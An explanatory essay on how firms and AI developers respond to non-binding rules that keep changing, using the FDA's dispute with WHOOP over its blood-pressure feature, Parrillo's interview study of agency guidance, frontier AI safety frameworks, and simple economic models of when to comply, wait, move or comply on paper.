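# How firms and AI developers respond to non-binding rules that keep changing

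## What non-binding rules are and how they change

Governments tell firms how to behave through laws and regulations, which courts enforce. They also publish or sponsor advice, codes and promises, which lawyers call soft law and courts do not enforce directly. Firms encounter soft law in medicine, banking, data protection and, more recently, the development of advanced AI. Authorities can rewrite it quickly, sometimes within months, so a firm often has to decide how much to spend on meeting an expectation that may soon change.

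WHOOP, a Boston company that makes screenless fitness bands, added a feature called Blood Pressure Insights that gave wearers a daily estimate of their blood pressure. In the United States, a product intended for diagnosing or treating disease is a medical device, and its maker generally needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. In two meetings in May 2025 and a letter in June, WHOOP argued that its feature was wellness software, which the law exempts. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July, rejected that argument on the grounds that a blood-pressure reading is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. It added that a false reading could delay treatment, so the feature was too risky for the agency's lenient policy on "general wellness" products. The letter gave WHOOP fifteen business days to reply and mentioned seizure, injunctions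 and fines.

WHOOP could pay for an application, switch the feature off, or carry on. It carried on, and said in August that it would not disable the tool, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). On 6 January 2026, less than six months after the letter, the FDA replaced its wellness policy. The new policy, *General Wellness* (2026), allows a sensor that estimates blood pressure to count as a wellness product if it meets six conditions. For instance, the maker may not steer users towards medical treatment, and may not show clinical-looking numbers without validating them. WHOOP changed the feature and its labelling. On 17 June 2026, the FDA wrote in its *Closeout Letter* (2026) that it did not intend to enforce the device requirements against the modified product.

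Holding out partly worked for WHOOP. Had it applied for clearance in July, it would have paid for something the agency stopped requiring in January, at least for products that meet the conditions. Makers of other blood-pressure products, which the FDA cited in its letter as precedents, had already gone through clearance. But WHOOP did have to alter its product, and it spent months selling under threat of seizure while guessing what the agency would do next. It had only a hint to go on, not a revised policy. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, point out that weeks before the letter the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy, had told a congressional committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearables, and had named WHOOP's among them.

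### What makes a rule non-binding

The statute that the FDA cited against WHOOP is binding law, while the wellness policy, which the agency rewrote, is soft law. Law professor Gary Marchant gives the usual definition of soft law in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describing instruments that "set forth substantive expectations but are not directly enforceable by government". The category is loose, and Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* lists examples ranging from a 1993 certification scheme for green buildings to blog posts and tweets by the Federal Trade Commission.

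Guidance is soft law issued by a public authority. It is a non-binding statement of how the authority interprets the law or will use its discretion. Parrillo (2018), in *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo*, counts even a letter to a single company as guidance if the agency publishes it and others take it as a sign of how the agency will treat them. By that standard, the warning to WHOOP was guidance for every other maker of wearables.

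American lawyers call a binding regulation a legislative rule. To make one, an agency usually goes through notice and comment, in which it publishes a proposal, takes comments from the public and answers them at length. An agency can issue guidance without this procedure, but the guidance is not legally binding. In *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015), the Supreme Court repeated that an agency's interpretations "do not have the force and effect of law".

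The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, offers a practical way to tell binding rules from policy statements. An agency may act against a firm for breaking a binding rule, but it should never treat a departure from a policy statement as sufficient grounds for action. The FDA followed this principle with WHOOP. It accused the company of selling an unauthorised device, which breaches the statute, and cited its wellness policy only to explain why the policy did not protect the company. The FDA also states in its guidance that "should" means a suggestion and that a firm may take another approach if it satisfies the law.

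Three further terms need separating from guidance:

- A code of practice is a set of practices drawn up for an industry, which firms choose to sign. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI is an example. It gives detail to duties that the EU's AI Act states broadly. A firm that declines to sign still has to obey the Act.
- A voluntary commitment is a firm's own promise, with or without a government in the room. Sixteen AI companies made one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. There may be no statute behind it at all.
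- Enforcement discretion is an authority's announced choice not to enforce a requirement against certain products or firms. The requirement stays on the books. WHOOP's closeout letter covers one product in one form, and the FDA expressly excluded any later modification.

Parrillo interviewed 135 officials, industry people and campaigners about federal guidance, a form of soft law. The interviews showed that firms often feel strong pressure to follow it, though the pressure varies a great deal between fields.

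### Why authorities use guidance and keep rewriting it

The most obvious reason agencies issue guidance instead of binding rules is that it is faster. Notice-and-comment rulemaking is slow and takes a lot of staff time, and an agency can only handle so many rules at once. A drug company executive told Parrillo that he could see the case for proper rulemaking in the abstract, but preferred to know what the FDA was thinking "rather than wait twenty years".

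Firms also ask for guidance. The lawyer for the home appliance makers' association said that without it his members would be "cast adrift". A former official of the Securities and Exchange Commission remembered spending thirty hours a week answering companies' questions by telephone. The answers were inconsistent, and companies that called had an advantage over those that did not, so the commission moved towards publishing general guidance instead. Across a government, this demand produces a large volume of guidance. Parrillo cites estimates that some agencies' guidance runs to twenty, forty or even two hundred times the page count of their regulations.

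An authority may also choose non-binding rules because it does not yet understand a technology. It can then state its current view and keep the right to change it. ACUS judges policy statements generally better than binding rules in such conditions, and BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* makes the same case for AI, where legislation moves more slowly than the technology.

Outsiders have less say in guidance than in binding rules. Parrillo replies that an agency forbidden to issue guidance may stop explaining itself, leaving firms to learn what it wants by losing cases. He regards that as the worst outcome for transparency. His argument is a good reason to allow guidance, but a weaker reason to let an agency reverse it without consulting anyone, which American law also allows.

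According to the *Harvard Law Review* comment *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n*, the federal appeals court in Washington began in 1997 to require notice and comment for certain changes of interpretation, because it feared that agencies would otherwise use interpretations to amend regulations without that process. The Supreme Court ended the requirement in 2015, in a dispute over overtime pay for mortgage-loan officers. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) reports that the Labor Department had written in 1999 and 2001 that these employees were entitled to overtime. The lenders' trade association later asked for a new opinion, and in 2006 the department said they were not entitled to it. In 2010, under a new president, the department withdrew the 2006 opinion and returned to its stricter view, although the statute had not changed.

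Lobbying and a change of government, both visible there, are common causes of revision. Court challenges can also lead to revision. If an agency promises firms lenient treatment too rigidly, the people the statute protects can sue, and the agency may then have to rework the guidance or start a full rulemaking. New evidence is the most defensible reason to revise, and it should often prompt changes where an authority published early because it was unsure.

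In practice, a rule may change for several reasons at once. When the FDA revised its wellness policy, its commissioner, Martin Makary, said that "markets want predictability". Foley's *Digital Health Policy* mentions this remark alongside the confusion that the WHOOP letter had caused in the industry. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the revision came from that confusion, how much from WHOOP's arguments and how much from the health secretary's liking for wearables. That uncertainty matters to a firm trying to predict the next revision.

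### Four kinds of revision

A revision is any published change to an expectation. The useful way to sort revisions is by how they change the status of a particular product or practice.

An authority tightens an expectation when a practice that used to meet it no longer does, and loosens it when a practice that used to fail now passes. A clarifying revision adds definitions, examples or plainer wording without changing which practices pass. A withdrawal removes the statement and leaves firms with whatever law already applies.

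Withdrawing a non-binding statement eases the pressure on firms if the statement made demands of them, but adds to it if the statement protected them. The Labor Department's 2006 letter had shielded lenders from overtime claims, so its withdrawal affected them like a stricter rule.

An authority's own label for a revision is not much help, because almost every authority claims to be clarifying. The FDA introduced its 2026 text as a way "to provide clarity". Covington, in *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), reads it as a departure from the agency's position of the previous summer. Covington is right about the product test, since the revision changed how some blood-pressure features are classified. The warning letter of July 2025 is a harder case. The FDA presented it as consistent with how it had always treated blood-pressure products, while Gonzalez and colleagues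 called it aggressive. A firm that had read the old policy generously would have experienced the letter as a tightening, although the FDA had not changed the policy's wording.

### Four responses

Firms that face an expectation of this sort, and expect it to change, tend to do one of four things.

Anticipatory compliance means meeting an expectation before it is final, takes effect or is enforced. For example, a wearable maker would be complying in anticipation if it applied for FDA clearance while the agency was still arguing with WHOOP.

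Waiting means delaying compliance or a product because the expectation is likely to change. WHOOP's conduct looks like waiting, but the company said the device rules had never applied to it. Outsiders can't always tell whether a firm is waiting for a rule to change or believes the rule doesn't apply to it.

Forum shopping is choosing a country, regulator, licence or legal form because its expectations are lighter or clearer. In the United States, for example, a firm might design a gadget to count as a consumer product rather than a medical device, so that it falls under a different agency and avoids the FDA's device reviewers.

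Paper compliance means adopting the visible signs of compliance, such as policies and notices, without the conduct they are meant to ensure. Disclaimers are the classic example. WHOOP used them, but the FDA found that they could not outweigh a design meant to show people their blood pressure.

A single firm can do several of these at once, in different departments or different markets.

### Frontier safety frameworks

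AI companies have their own form of soft law, called frontier safety frameworks. A framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025.

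Most of these safety policies work like a set of if-then promises. The company lists ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, most often by helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. For each danger, it sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. It tests its models against the thresholds, usually before release and at intervals afterwards. When a model reaches one, the company strengthens security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and adds limits on what users can get the model to do. If these safeguards are not ready, the company holds the model back.

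In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could, for example, help an expert devise a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well.

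METR found safeguards on use in all twelve frameworks, but capability thresholds and conditions for halting a release in only nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve contain a passage about revising the framework, but they differ from older kinds of soft law in who controls the changes. An AI company writes its own framework, judges whether it has kept to it, and decides when to change it, whereas the FDA wrote the wellness policy and WHOOP had to guess what the agency would do next.

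AI developers openly provide for revision in their frameworks. OpenAI calls its framework "a living document". Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, reserved the right to raise its threshold, with its board's approval, if evidence emerged that more capable models were safe. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes and the board approves them. These frameworks also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026, whereas the FDA's 2019 wellness policy stood for more than six years.

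A company that finds its own promise too burdensome can amend it. In February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), Anthropic dropped an implied commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low, partly on the ground that rivals would not pause with it, and added regular public risk reports. A firm has less reason to wait for the next revision when it can write that revision itself. Compliance that exists only on paper also gets harder to spot, because the firm decides what counts as compliance. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) scored the companies' frameworks and found that a company combining every leading practice of its peers would have reached only 51%, almost triple the median score.

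Governments have begun to set expectations for company frameworks. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. The EU's code asks signatories for a change log that explains how and why they changed their frameworks. Both leave much of the content to the company. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, which may leave it freer to rewrite the voluntary one.

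## Judging how binding a non-binding rule is in practice

WHOOP kept selling its blood-pressure feature for months after the FDA told the company in writing that it was breaking the law. Drug companies that need FDA approval are far more willing to do what the agency asks. The general counsel of GlaxoSmithKline remarked that if the FDA says "jump" during an approval, a company asks "how high?" The wording of guidance rarely explains such differences, because agencies have learned to write "should" and add a disclaimer no matter what they expect firms to do.

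In *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, Parrillo instead looks for the explanation in the firm's position. The article draws on interviews he did for ACUS between September 2016 and July 2017 with 135 people, covering eight areas of federal regulation. He asked ACUS's contacts inside and outside government who had experience with guidance, interviewed those people and asked them for more names. About half of the interviewees worked in industry, and nearly half were experts on either the FDA or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). He used no fixed questionnaire, and most conversations were about why firms follow guidance and whether officials let them depart from it.

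Open-ended interviews can uncover things a survey would miss, such as which department in a company reads the guidance. They can't show how common a practice is, as Edward Rubin notes in a review for Jotwell, though he finds it convincing when several people with decades of experience call one widespread. The choice of interviewees also matters. Thirty-five were serving officials and another 58 had once worked for an agency, so more than two-thirds had seen guidance from the government's side. A chain of referrals that begins in Washington probably also reaches large firms' lawyers more easily than small employers.

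### What makes firms follow guidance

Firms have a strong reason to follow guidance when they need an agency's permission to sell a product or get paid. The pressure is greater when the permission is valuable, approval is uncertain, reapplying is costly and the agency is free to delay. All of these conditions apply to drug companies. They spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on studies before they apply. If a company asks to run a study differently from the guidance, the FDA often replies, "you can, but it will be a review issue", which means the company won't learn whether the FDA accepts the change until it has paid for the study. A trade association official told Parrillo that companies seeking approval almost always follow even draft guidance.

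The prospect of delay can be enough to make firms follow a non-binding rule. A carmaker can't sell a new model until the EPA certifies its emissions, and a wait of a year or two lets a competitor get ahead. A paper mill also needs an EPA permit, but its old one stays in force while the agency considers the renewal, so mills argue back. Pesticide makers do whatever the EPA wants until it registers their product, but afterwards, an official said, they are in a strong position to reply, "thanks, we're not interested". The pesticide case is some of the best evidence in the study because the firm and the agency stay the same and only the need for permission changes.

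Frequent inspection has a similar effect. Federal inspectors visited each mine four times a year, and operators knew them personally and received guidance from them "all the time".

Banks treat guidance as more binding because they have a continuing relationship with their examiners. Banking rules are so complicated that a bank will always be breaking one somewhere, and it wants its examiners to treat the lapse as an honest mistake. A former senior Federal Reserve official therefore advised banks never to tell an examiner that something "was only guidance". One bank even accepted criticism based on an article that the examiner had written for the Federal Reserve's magazine. But a former consumer-finance manager thought a bank might antagonise its regulator over a business worth $100 million, though not over one worth $10 million or $20 million. Guidance against risky loans can therefore block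 lending to poorer customers, where less money is at stake.

Some of this fear of retaliation may be misplaced. Several people who dealt with the FDA said that companies exaggerate the risk and that reviewers decide applications on the data. But a company that believes its reputation affects decisions will still act on that belief.

Sanctions matter when they are severe and the agency is willing to use them. The health department can exclude a hospital from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and at least three hospitals closed rapidly after exclusion. It rarely excludes hospitals, but few can risk it. Fines worry large companies less, because the company pays them, not its executives, and they are often small compared with the product's revenue.

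Bad publicity can cost a company more than the fine, depending on who was hurt. In share-price studies that Parrillo cites, a company that cheats its own customers or shareholders loses far more market value than it eventually pays in penalties, about seven times as much in cases of accounting fraud. When the victims are outsiders, as with pollution, the loss roughly equals the penalties and damages.

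The people who handle guidance inside a company often favour following it. In drug and device companies, these people are regulatory affairs staff, who usually trained as scientists or engineers. Coleen Klasmeier, a former FDA lawyer who advises such companies, said that these staff treat guidance as "the law" and see a disagreement with the agency as a failure. Outside contractors can have the same effect at small firms. Many doctors' practices, for example, pay specialist companies to do their Medicare billing, and those companies follow the guidance closely. The power of compliance staff varies from firm to firm, and there is little public data on it.

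### Where guidance has little force

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, lacked almost all of these advantages with smaller employers. It doesn't approve anything in advance. It had so few inspectors that the average employer could expect a visit about once a century, and its fines were often $3,000 to $5,000. Few firms with under 500 employees had a full-time safety specialist. John Newquist, who worked at OSHA for 29 years, said the average construction company or manufacturer followed its guidance "not at all". Other interviewees said nobody really knew. Large companies paid more attention, but some of their safety departments knew more than OSHA did and felt free to disagree with it.

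In consumer protection, the Federal Trade Commission dealt with firms mainly by suing them, and even with guidance in place, it had to prove each violation separately. David Vladeck, who once ran its consumer protection bureau, recalled that the commission brought about 25 slow lawsuits against debt-settlement scams while many other scams continued. Only a binding rule, which made the cases quick to win, drove the scams out. Guidance also did little to change how reputable advertisers behaved, because the commission could usually win only against firms that fell below standards the industry already accepted.

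The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices consumer lending, got different results from banks and nonbanks. It examined all of the roughly 150 large banks under its authority, but never examined many of the more than 15,000 nonbanks it oversaw, such as payday lenders and debt collectors. Nonbanks did not need federal permission to merge or open a branch, and often had no compliance officer. A former official said nonbanks often "hope the agency will never find them". Large mortgage servicers, which the bureau did examine, behaved more like banks.

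### Exceptions and changes

A firm under pressure to follow a non-binding rule can still depart from it if officials grant an exception. They often refuse, even when they think the firm has a point, because its competitors would complain or ask for the same treatment and Congress might suspect favouritism. Someone also has to check the firm's evidence, and a busy superior usually has to approve the exception. Workload matters too. One former FDA lawyer found the office for new drugs more flexible than the office for generics, which handled about ten times as many applications. Firms seldom appeal because they expect to deal with the same reviewer again.

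Parrillo recommends what he calls principled flexibility, in which the agency publishes its reasons for each exception and offers the same exception to every firm in a similar position. This takes staff time that many agencies don't have. Many firms prefer this consistency to greater flexibility. Klasmeier heard far more complaints about reviewers ignoring guidance than about reviewers following it too closely.

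One reason is the money firms have already spent. James Conrad, a former lawyer for the chemical industry's trade association, said a firm wants to avoid investing in one approach and having to switch later. Parrillo adds that such investments can lead firms to defend the existing guidance. He does not estimate the cost of switching, so the study supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

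Loosening an expectation can also cause trouble for firms that comply. When the EPA calls a requirement a "low priority" for enforcement, some companies stop meeting it, and those that still comply are at a disadvantage. An environmental lawyer at a large company thought compliance staff were about evenly split on whether they welcomed such announcements.

A revision may change little in practice. The Army Corps of Engineers decides about 45,000 times a year whether federal water-pollution law covers a piece of land. The Obama administration issued draft guidance to change how the Corps made these decisions, but according to an environmental campaigner, field staff went on as before because they were still filling in a checklist based on the Bush administration's guidance. A firm trying to predict a revision's effect should therefore look at the forms and instructions that front-line staff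 use.

### Is guidance coercion by another name?

Critics say that agencies use guidance to impose rules without the procedure the law requires. Robert Anthony, a former chairman of ACUS, wrote in 1992 that agencies often issue guidance with the "intent or effect of imposing a practical binding norm". The Regulatory Review's *Understanding and Addressing Controversies About Agency Guidance* (2018) calls this the classic statement of the fear, and notes that Anthony concentrated on intent. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Restoring Good Guidance Practices* (2024) argues that agencies often effectively change the law with little or no public input, and sometimes without firms noticing.

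The Justice Department took up the complaint in 2017 and 2018, with memos that restricted its own use of guidance. Democracy Forward (2021), an advocacy group, reports that another group, the New Civil Liberties Alliance, then petitioned it for binding regulations, arguing that the memos were themselves only guidance and did not bind the department enough.

Parrillo agrees with the critics that firms often have no practical choice, but he rejects their account of officials' motives. Congress decided that drugs need approval and that banks need examiners, so an official who issues guidance in those fields will get obedience whether or not he wants to coerce anyone. If guidance were improper merely because officials knew firms would obey it, Parrillo argues, many and perhaps most agencies could never issue any. He likewise attributes most refusals to grant exceptions to pressure for equal treatment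 and a shortage of staff.

Parrillo's account explains persuasively where the pressure comes from, but is less persuasive about why an agency chooses guidance in the first place. An official who can get nearly the same result as a regulation with far less effort has a good reason to skip the regulation, even without any ill will towards firms. Parrillo answers that the courts long ago stopped asking whether a policy's impact was large enough to need full rulemaking. That settles the legal point, but officials may still choose guidance to avoid rulemaking. His own interviews also include a case that fits his account poorly. After a 2006 regulation on drug labelling, the FDA rapidly issued about twenty guidance documents, which many people saw as an "end run" by career staff around the rule the White House had approved. His sample also includes many current and former officials, so it may lean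 towards charitable explanations.

A regulator's motive for issuing non-binding guidance hardly matters for predicting what firms will do. A firm that needs the regulator's approval feels the same pressure whatever the motive, and a front-page disclaimer that the guidance is non-binding does little to relieve it.

### A checklist

The conditions in Parrillo's study translate into signs that an outsider can look for.

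| Condition | Signs that firms will follow the guidance | Signs that they may not |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The firm can't sell or get paid without consent, and the agency can delay | The firm can launch first, or keeps its old permit while it waits |
| Inspection | Officials visit on a schedule | Most firms never meet an inspector |
| Relationship | The same officials will handle the firm's next request | The agency meets firms mainly in court |
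| Sanctions | The agency has recently shut firms out of the market or had people prosecuted | Fines are small beside revenue, and stronger powers go unused |
| Compliance staff | Full-time staff have a say in product decisions | There are none, or they think they know better than the agency |
| Exceptions | Officials routinely refuse them | Officials grant them and publish their reasons |

Parrillo gives the conditions no weights, so adding them up would suggest more precision than the evidence allows. A firm's need for agency approval can outweigh several weak conditions, as it does for pesticide makers, whom the EPA rarely inspects. It is best to apply the checklist to one expectation at a time and, because the interviews are about a decade old, to check the agency's current powers and staffing. The checklist covers only guidance that places demands on firms, because firms need no pressure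 to accept leniency.

A company that makes heart monitors, for example, can't sell a new model without FDA clearance. A failed application may mean repeating a study, and the company will probably meet the same few reviewers again, so its regulatory affairs staff will want to keep them happy. The company is therefore likely to follow the guidance, often while it is still a draft, and raise any objections quietly. The chief regulatory officer of Becton Dickinson, a large device maker, described doing this, explaining that a company can follow guidance it dislikes in its own application while its trade association presses for a change without naming the company. The pressure will probably ease once the product is on sale. WHOOP stayed outside the approval process from the start, maintaining that it needed no clearance.

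An AI company that needs no approval to release a model is much freer to ignore a non-binding rule. If a government recommends safety tests before release and the company skips them, the government can't delay the launch, and it may not find out unless officials visit or have a right to see internal results. The company probably has capable safety staff, but like the safety departments that knew more than OSHA, they may follow the recommendation only where they agree with it. Publicity may not help much either if the feared harm would fall mostly on outsiders. California's law penalizes a company for violating its own framework, but it doesn't enforce a government's separate advice about what the framework should contain.

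Parrillo did not study AI companies, but a forecast based on other industries suggests that the recommendation will affect the AI company less than FDA guidance affects the device maker, even if the wording is equally firm. The forecast would change if the company wanted to sell the model to a government that made the tests a condition of purchase. A former Medicare official said that healthcare providers follow the programme's guidance primarily because they want to get paid.

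## Working out whether a firm gains by complying now, waiting or moving

A firm that wants to stay on good terms with an agency still has to decide how much to spend on complying with a non-binding rule, and when. The wording may be too vague for the firm to tell how much is enough. The agency may also revise the rule, and the firm may then have to redo work it has already paid for. Economists have a model for each problem, and both are simple enough to work through with invented numbers. In the first, slightly vague wording makes a firm do more than the rule probably requires, but very vague wording can make it do nothing.

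### When the firm can't tell how much is enough

Calfee and Craswell analyse the problem of vague legal standards mathematically in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985). They also address it in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). In one of their examples, a railway's sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. The law requires "reasonable care", but the railway has to choose its spark arresters before a court decides what was reasonable.

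Uncertainty affects the railway in two opposing ways. The railway may do too little and go unpunished, which weakens its reason to spend on precautions. But each extra precaution also makes a finding against it less likely, which gives it a reason to spend more than the court will probably require.

Suppose a firm chooses a level of effort, x, and each unit of effort costs 1. If the authority later decides that x was too low, the firm loses 10. With guidance, this loss is more likely to be a delayed approval than a fine. The firm's best guess is that the standard is 5, and it thinks the other possibilities form a bell curve (a normal distribution) around 5. It chooses x to minimise

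x + 10 × (the chance that the standard is higher than x).

The result depends on the standard deviation, which measures how widely the possible standards are spread. About two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of 5.

| Standard deviation | Best effort | Chance of falling short | Expected total cost | Expected cost of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard known) | 5.0 | 0% | 5.0 | 10.0 |
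| 1 | 6.7 | 5% | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 12% | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 23% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 89% | 8.9 | 8.9 |

With a standard deviation of 1, a firm that stops at 5 has an even chance of falling short. Raising its effort to 6 costs 1 but cuts that chance to 16%, which saves 3.4 on average. The firm over-complies because extra effort costs less than it saves until effort reaches about 6.7.

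With a standard deviation of 4, the possible standards are so spread out that an extra unit of effort always reduces the chance of falling short by less than ten percentage points. The extra unit therefore saves less than the 1 it costs, however much effort the firm already makes. So the firm does nothing and hopes for a lenient reading, with an 11% chance that the standard requires no effort.

Between these cases, effort rises to about 7.4, is still above 7 when the standard deviation reaches 3, and drops to zero just beyond that. Slightly more vagueness could therefore make firms that exceed the guidance give up, a risk an official might miss because the firms' current effort makes the vagueness look harmless. The result is just as sensitive to the penalty. At a standard deviation of 4, raising the penalty from 10 to 12 brings effort from zero back up to 7.4.

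Raising the standard can also reduce the firm's effort. If the standard deviation is 3 and the authority raises the most likely standard from 5 to 6, the firm's best effort falls from 7.3 to zero. Calfee and Craswell found a similar paradox in a version of the model where the firm pays for all the harm it causes. There, a slightly stricter standard can lead a firm that already does too little to do even less, but only if small changes in behaviour sharply change its odds of being found liable.

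The numbers above are based on the same penalty for a near miss as for a gross failure. Calfee and Craswell also considered a penalty that covers only the harm beyond what the standard would have allowed. The penalty for a near miss is then almost zero, so the firm has no reason to leave a margin, and it always does less than would be best for society. An inspector who responds to small lapses with a mild comment may therefore get less effort from firms than one who treats every lapse as serious, at least where the rule is vague.

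Vague rules are expensive for firms that do try to comply. With a standard deviation of 1, the firm in the example expects to pay 7.1. It would be slightly better off with a clear standard of 7, although that is much stricter than its best guess of 5. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, use this kind of reasoning to explain why large, well-advised companies lobby for clear rules even when those rules are less favourable. According to its abstract, however, a firm that acts only after a cautious regulator has approved its plans can gain from legal uncertainty.

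### When the firm expects a revision

Even a firm that knows exactly what a rule requires today may hesitate if it expects the rule to change. Economists analyse such decisions with the theory of investment under uncertainty (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994). The theory is also called real options, because a chance to invest later resembles a financial option, which gives its holder the right but not the duty to buy something.

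Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a firm that can build a factory for $800. The factory will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now brings an expected profit of $300.

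Building now looks like a good investment, but waiting a year is better. The firm can then build only if the price has risen, and this plan is worth $386 today, even though the firm loses a year of sales and has an even chance of never building. Waiting has value because the firm can't recover the $800 if the price falls. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the lost year of sales would matter more than the risk of a price fall.

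Pindyck notes that the uncertainty could equally be about government policy, such as whether a subsidy will last. The result doesn't depend on the firm disliking risk. The effect can be large. McDonald and Siegel found in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that, under quite ordinary assumptions, a firm may do best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

Money spent on compliance is often just as hard to recover as the cost of a factory. If a company runs a clinical study to suit one version of a guidance document, it can't sell the study when the next version asks for a different one. The same reasoning leads to a rough test of whether a firm should comply now or wait for a revision. The test is a simplified illustration and uses five quantities:

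- C is the cost of complying.
- p is the chance that the authority changes the requirement.
- s is the share of the spending that the firm would have to redo after a change.
- r is the saving from delay, as a share of C. It includes the interest the firm earns by keeping its money longer.
- L is the loss the firm expects from being out of line while it waits.

A firm that complies now pays C and, with probability p, pays for a share s of the work again. Its expected cost is C + psC. A firm that waits pays once, for whichever version survives, and saves rC by paying later, but it bears the loss L in the meantime. Its expected cost is C − rC + L. Complying now is cheaper when

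C + psC < C − rC + L, which simplifies to L > C(r + ps).

Suppose that compliance costs $10 million, a rule change would undo half the work, and waiting saves 5% of that cost. If the firm puts the chance of a change at 60%, it should comply now only if it expects to lose more than $3.5 million by waiting. If it puts the chance at 10%, the threshold falls to $1 million. A firm that expects to lose $2 million would therefore wait in the first case and comply now in the second, although the rule and the penalties are the same.

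Firms rarely know p, and outsiders know even less about what a firm believes. It can help to calculate the chance of revision that would make the firm indifferent. With an expected loss of $2 million, that chance is 30%. A forecaster then only has to judge whether the firm thinks a revision is more or less likely than that, which is easier than estimating an exact figure.

So far the authority has only amended the requirement. It might also drop it altogether, as the FDA did for some blood-pressure features six months after it warned WHOOP. Call the chance of this q. An early complier has then wasted all its money, while a firm that waited never has to pay. The expected cost of waiting falls to (1 − q)(C − rC) + L, and the condition for complying now becomes

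L > C(r + ps + q(1 − r)).

With a 10% chance of an amendment and a separate 30% chance that the authority drops the requirement, the threshold rises from $1 million to $3.85 million. If the 30% were instead an extra chance of an amendment, the threshold would rise only to $2.5 million. Rumours that an authority may drop a requirement should therefore delay compliance much more than rumours that it may amend one.

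A firm can comply in part. Suppose half of the $10 million goes on things any version of the rule would need, such as record-keeping, and the other half on things a change would make useless, such as a particular report format. At a 60% chance of amendment, with no chance of withdrawal, the firm should do the first half now if doing so reduces its expected loss by more than $250,000. It should do the second half now if that reduces its expected loss by more than $3.25 million. Many firms will do the first half early and leave the rest, so an official who sees partial compliance shouldn't assume that the firm is stalling or that it will go on to comply fully.

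Marcus, Aragon-Correa and Pinkse (2011), in *Firms, Regulatory Uncertainty, and the Natural Environment*, describe a related approach they call "robust", in which a firm chooses investments that will be worthwhile whatever the rules turn out to be. Electric utilities do this by investing in coal, gas, wind and nuclear power at once. Start-ups usually can't afford several investments at once, so an unpredictable rule is harder on them than on a large competitor.

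### Moving, lobbying and complying on paper

A firm can also move to another regulator. Suppose compliance there would cost $4 million, with a 10% chance of a change that undoes half the work, so the expected cost is $4.2 million. At home, compliance costs $10 million, the chance of amendment is 60%, and the firm expects to lose $3 million if it waits. Waiting at home is cheaper than complying now, with an expected cost of $12.5 million compared with $13 million. The firm gains by moving if the move itself, including any lost sales, costs less than $8.3 million.

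If the home authority convinced the firm that the chance of amendment was only 10%, complying at home would cost $10.5 million, and the firm would move only if moving cost less than $6.3 million. This would make moving less attractive without relaxing the rule. This fits research on China that Marcus and colleagues summarise, which found that firms accepted stricter environmental enforcement as long as it made the future more certain.

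Moving to escape uncertainty helps much less if the firm still wants to sell to customers at home, because it may then have to satisfy both regulators and could face more uncertainty than before. *U.S. corporations' climate change strategies in response to foreign and domestic regulation* found that companies with experience of both domestic and foreign rules were less likely to make plans to cut emissions than those with experience of only one.

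Waiting becomes more attractive if the firm can influence the revision. In the earlier case with a 10% chance of amendment, the threshold was $1 million. It rises to $2.4 million if a $500,000 lobbying campaign would create a 20% chance that the authority drops the rule. Only a firm that hasn't yet complied gains from this, since one that has complied can't get its money back.

But influence can also be a reason to comply early. If the firm can persuade the authority to base the next version on what the firm has already done, a revision will cost it nothing. With a 60% chance of amendment, the threshold then falls from $3.5 million to $500,000. Marcus and colleagues describe firms that try to shape environmental policy around their existing strengths, and they warn that the strategy is risky. What an influential firm will do therefore depends partly on whether it is lobbying to remove the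 rule or to have its own methods adopted.

Paper compliance makes it cheaper to wait. Take a firm that faces a 60% chance of amendment and expects to lose $5 million by waiting. It should comply now, at an expected cost of $13 million, because waiting would cost $14.5 million. But if it could halve the expected loss by publishing a policy and setting up a committee for $300,000, waiting would cost only $12.3 million, and the firm would put off the real work. The study of American companies starts from a similar expectation that uncertainty encourages firms to signal involvement cheaply and discourages commitments that outsiders could hold them to. Marcus and colleagues also report research by Delmas and Burbano, who blame limited and uncertain regulation for the rapid spread of greenwashing (misleading environmental claims by firms).

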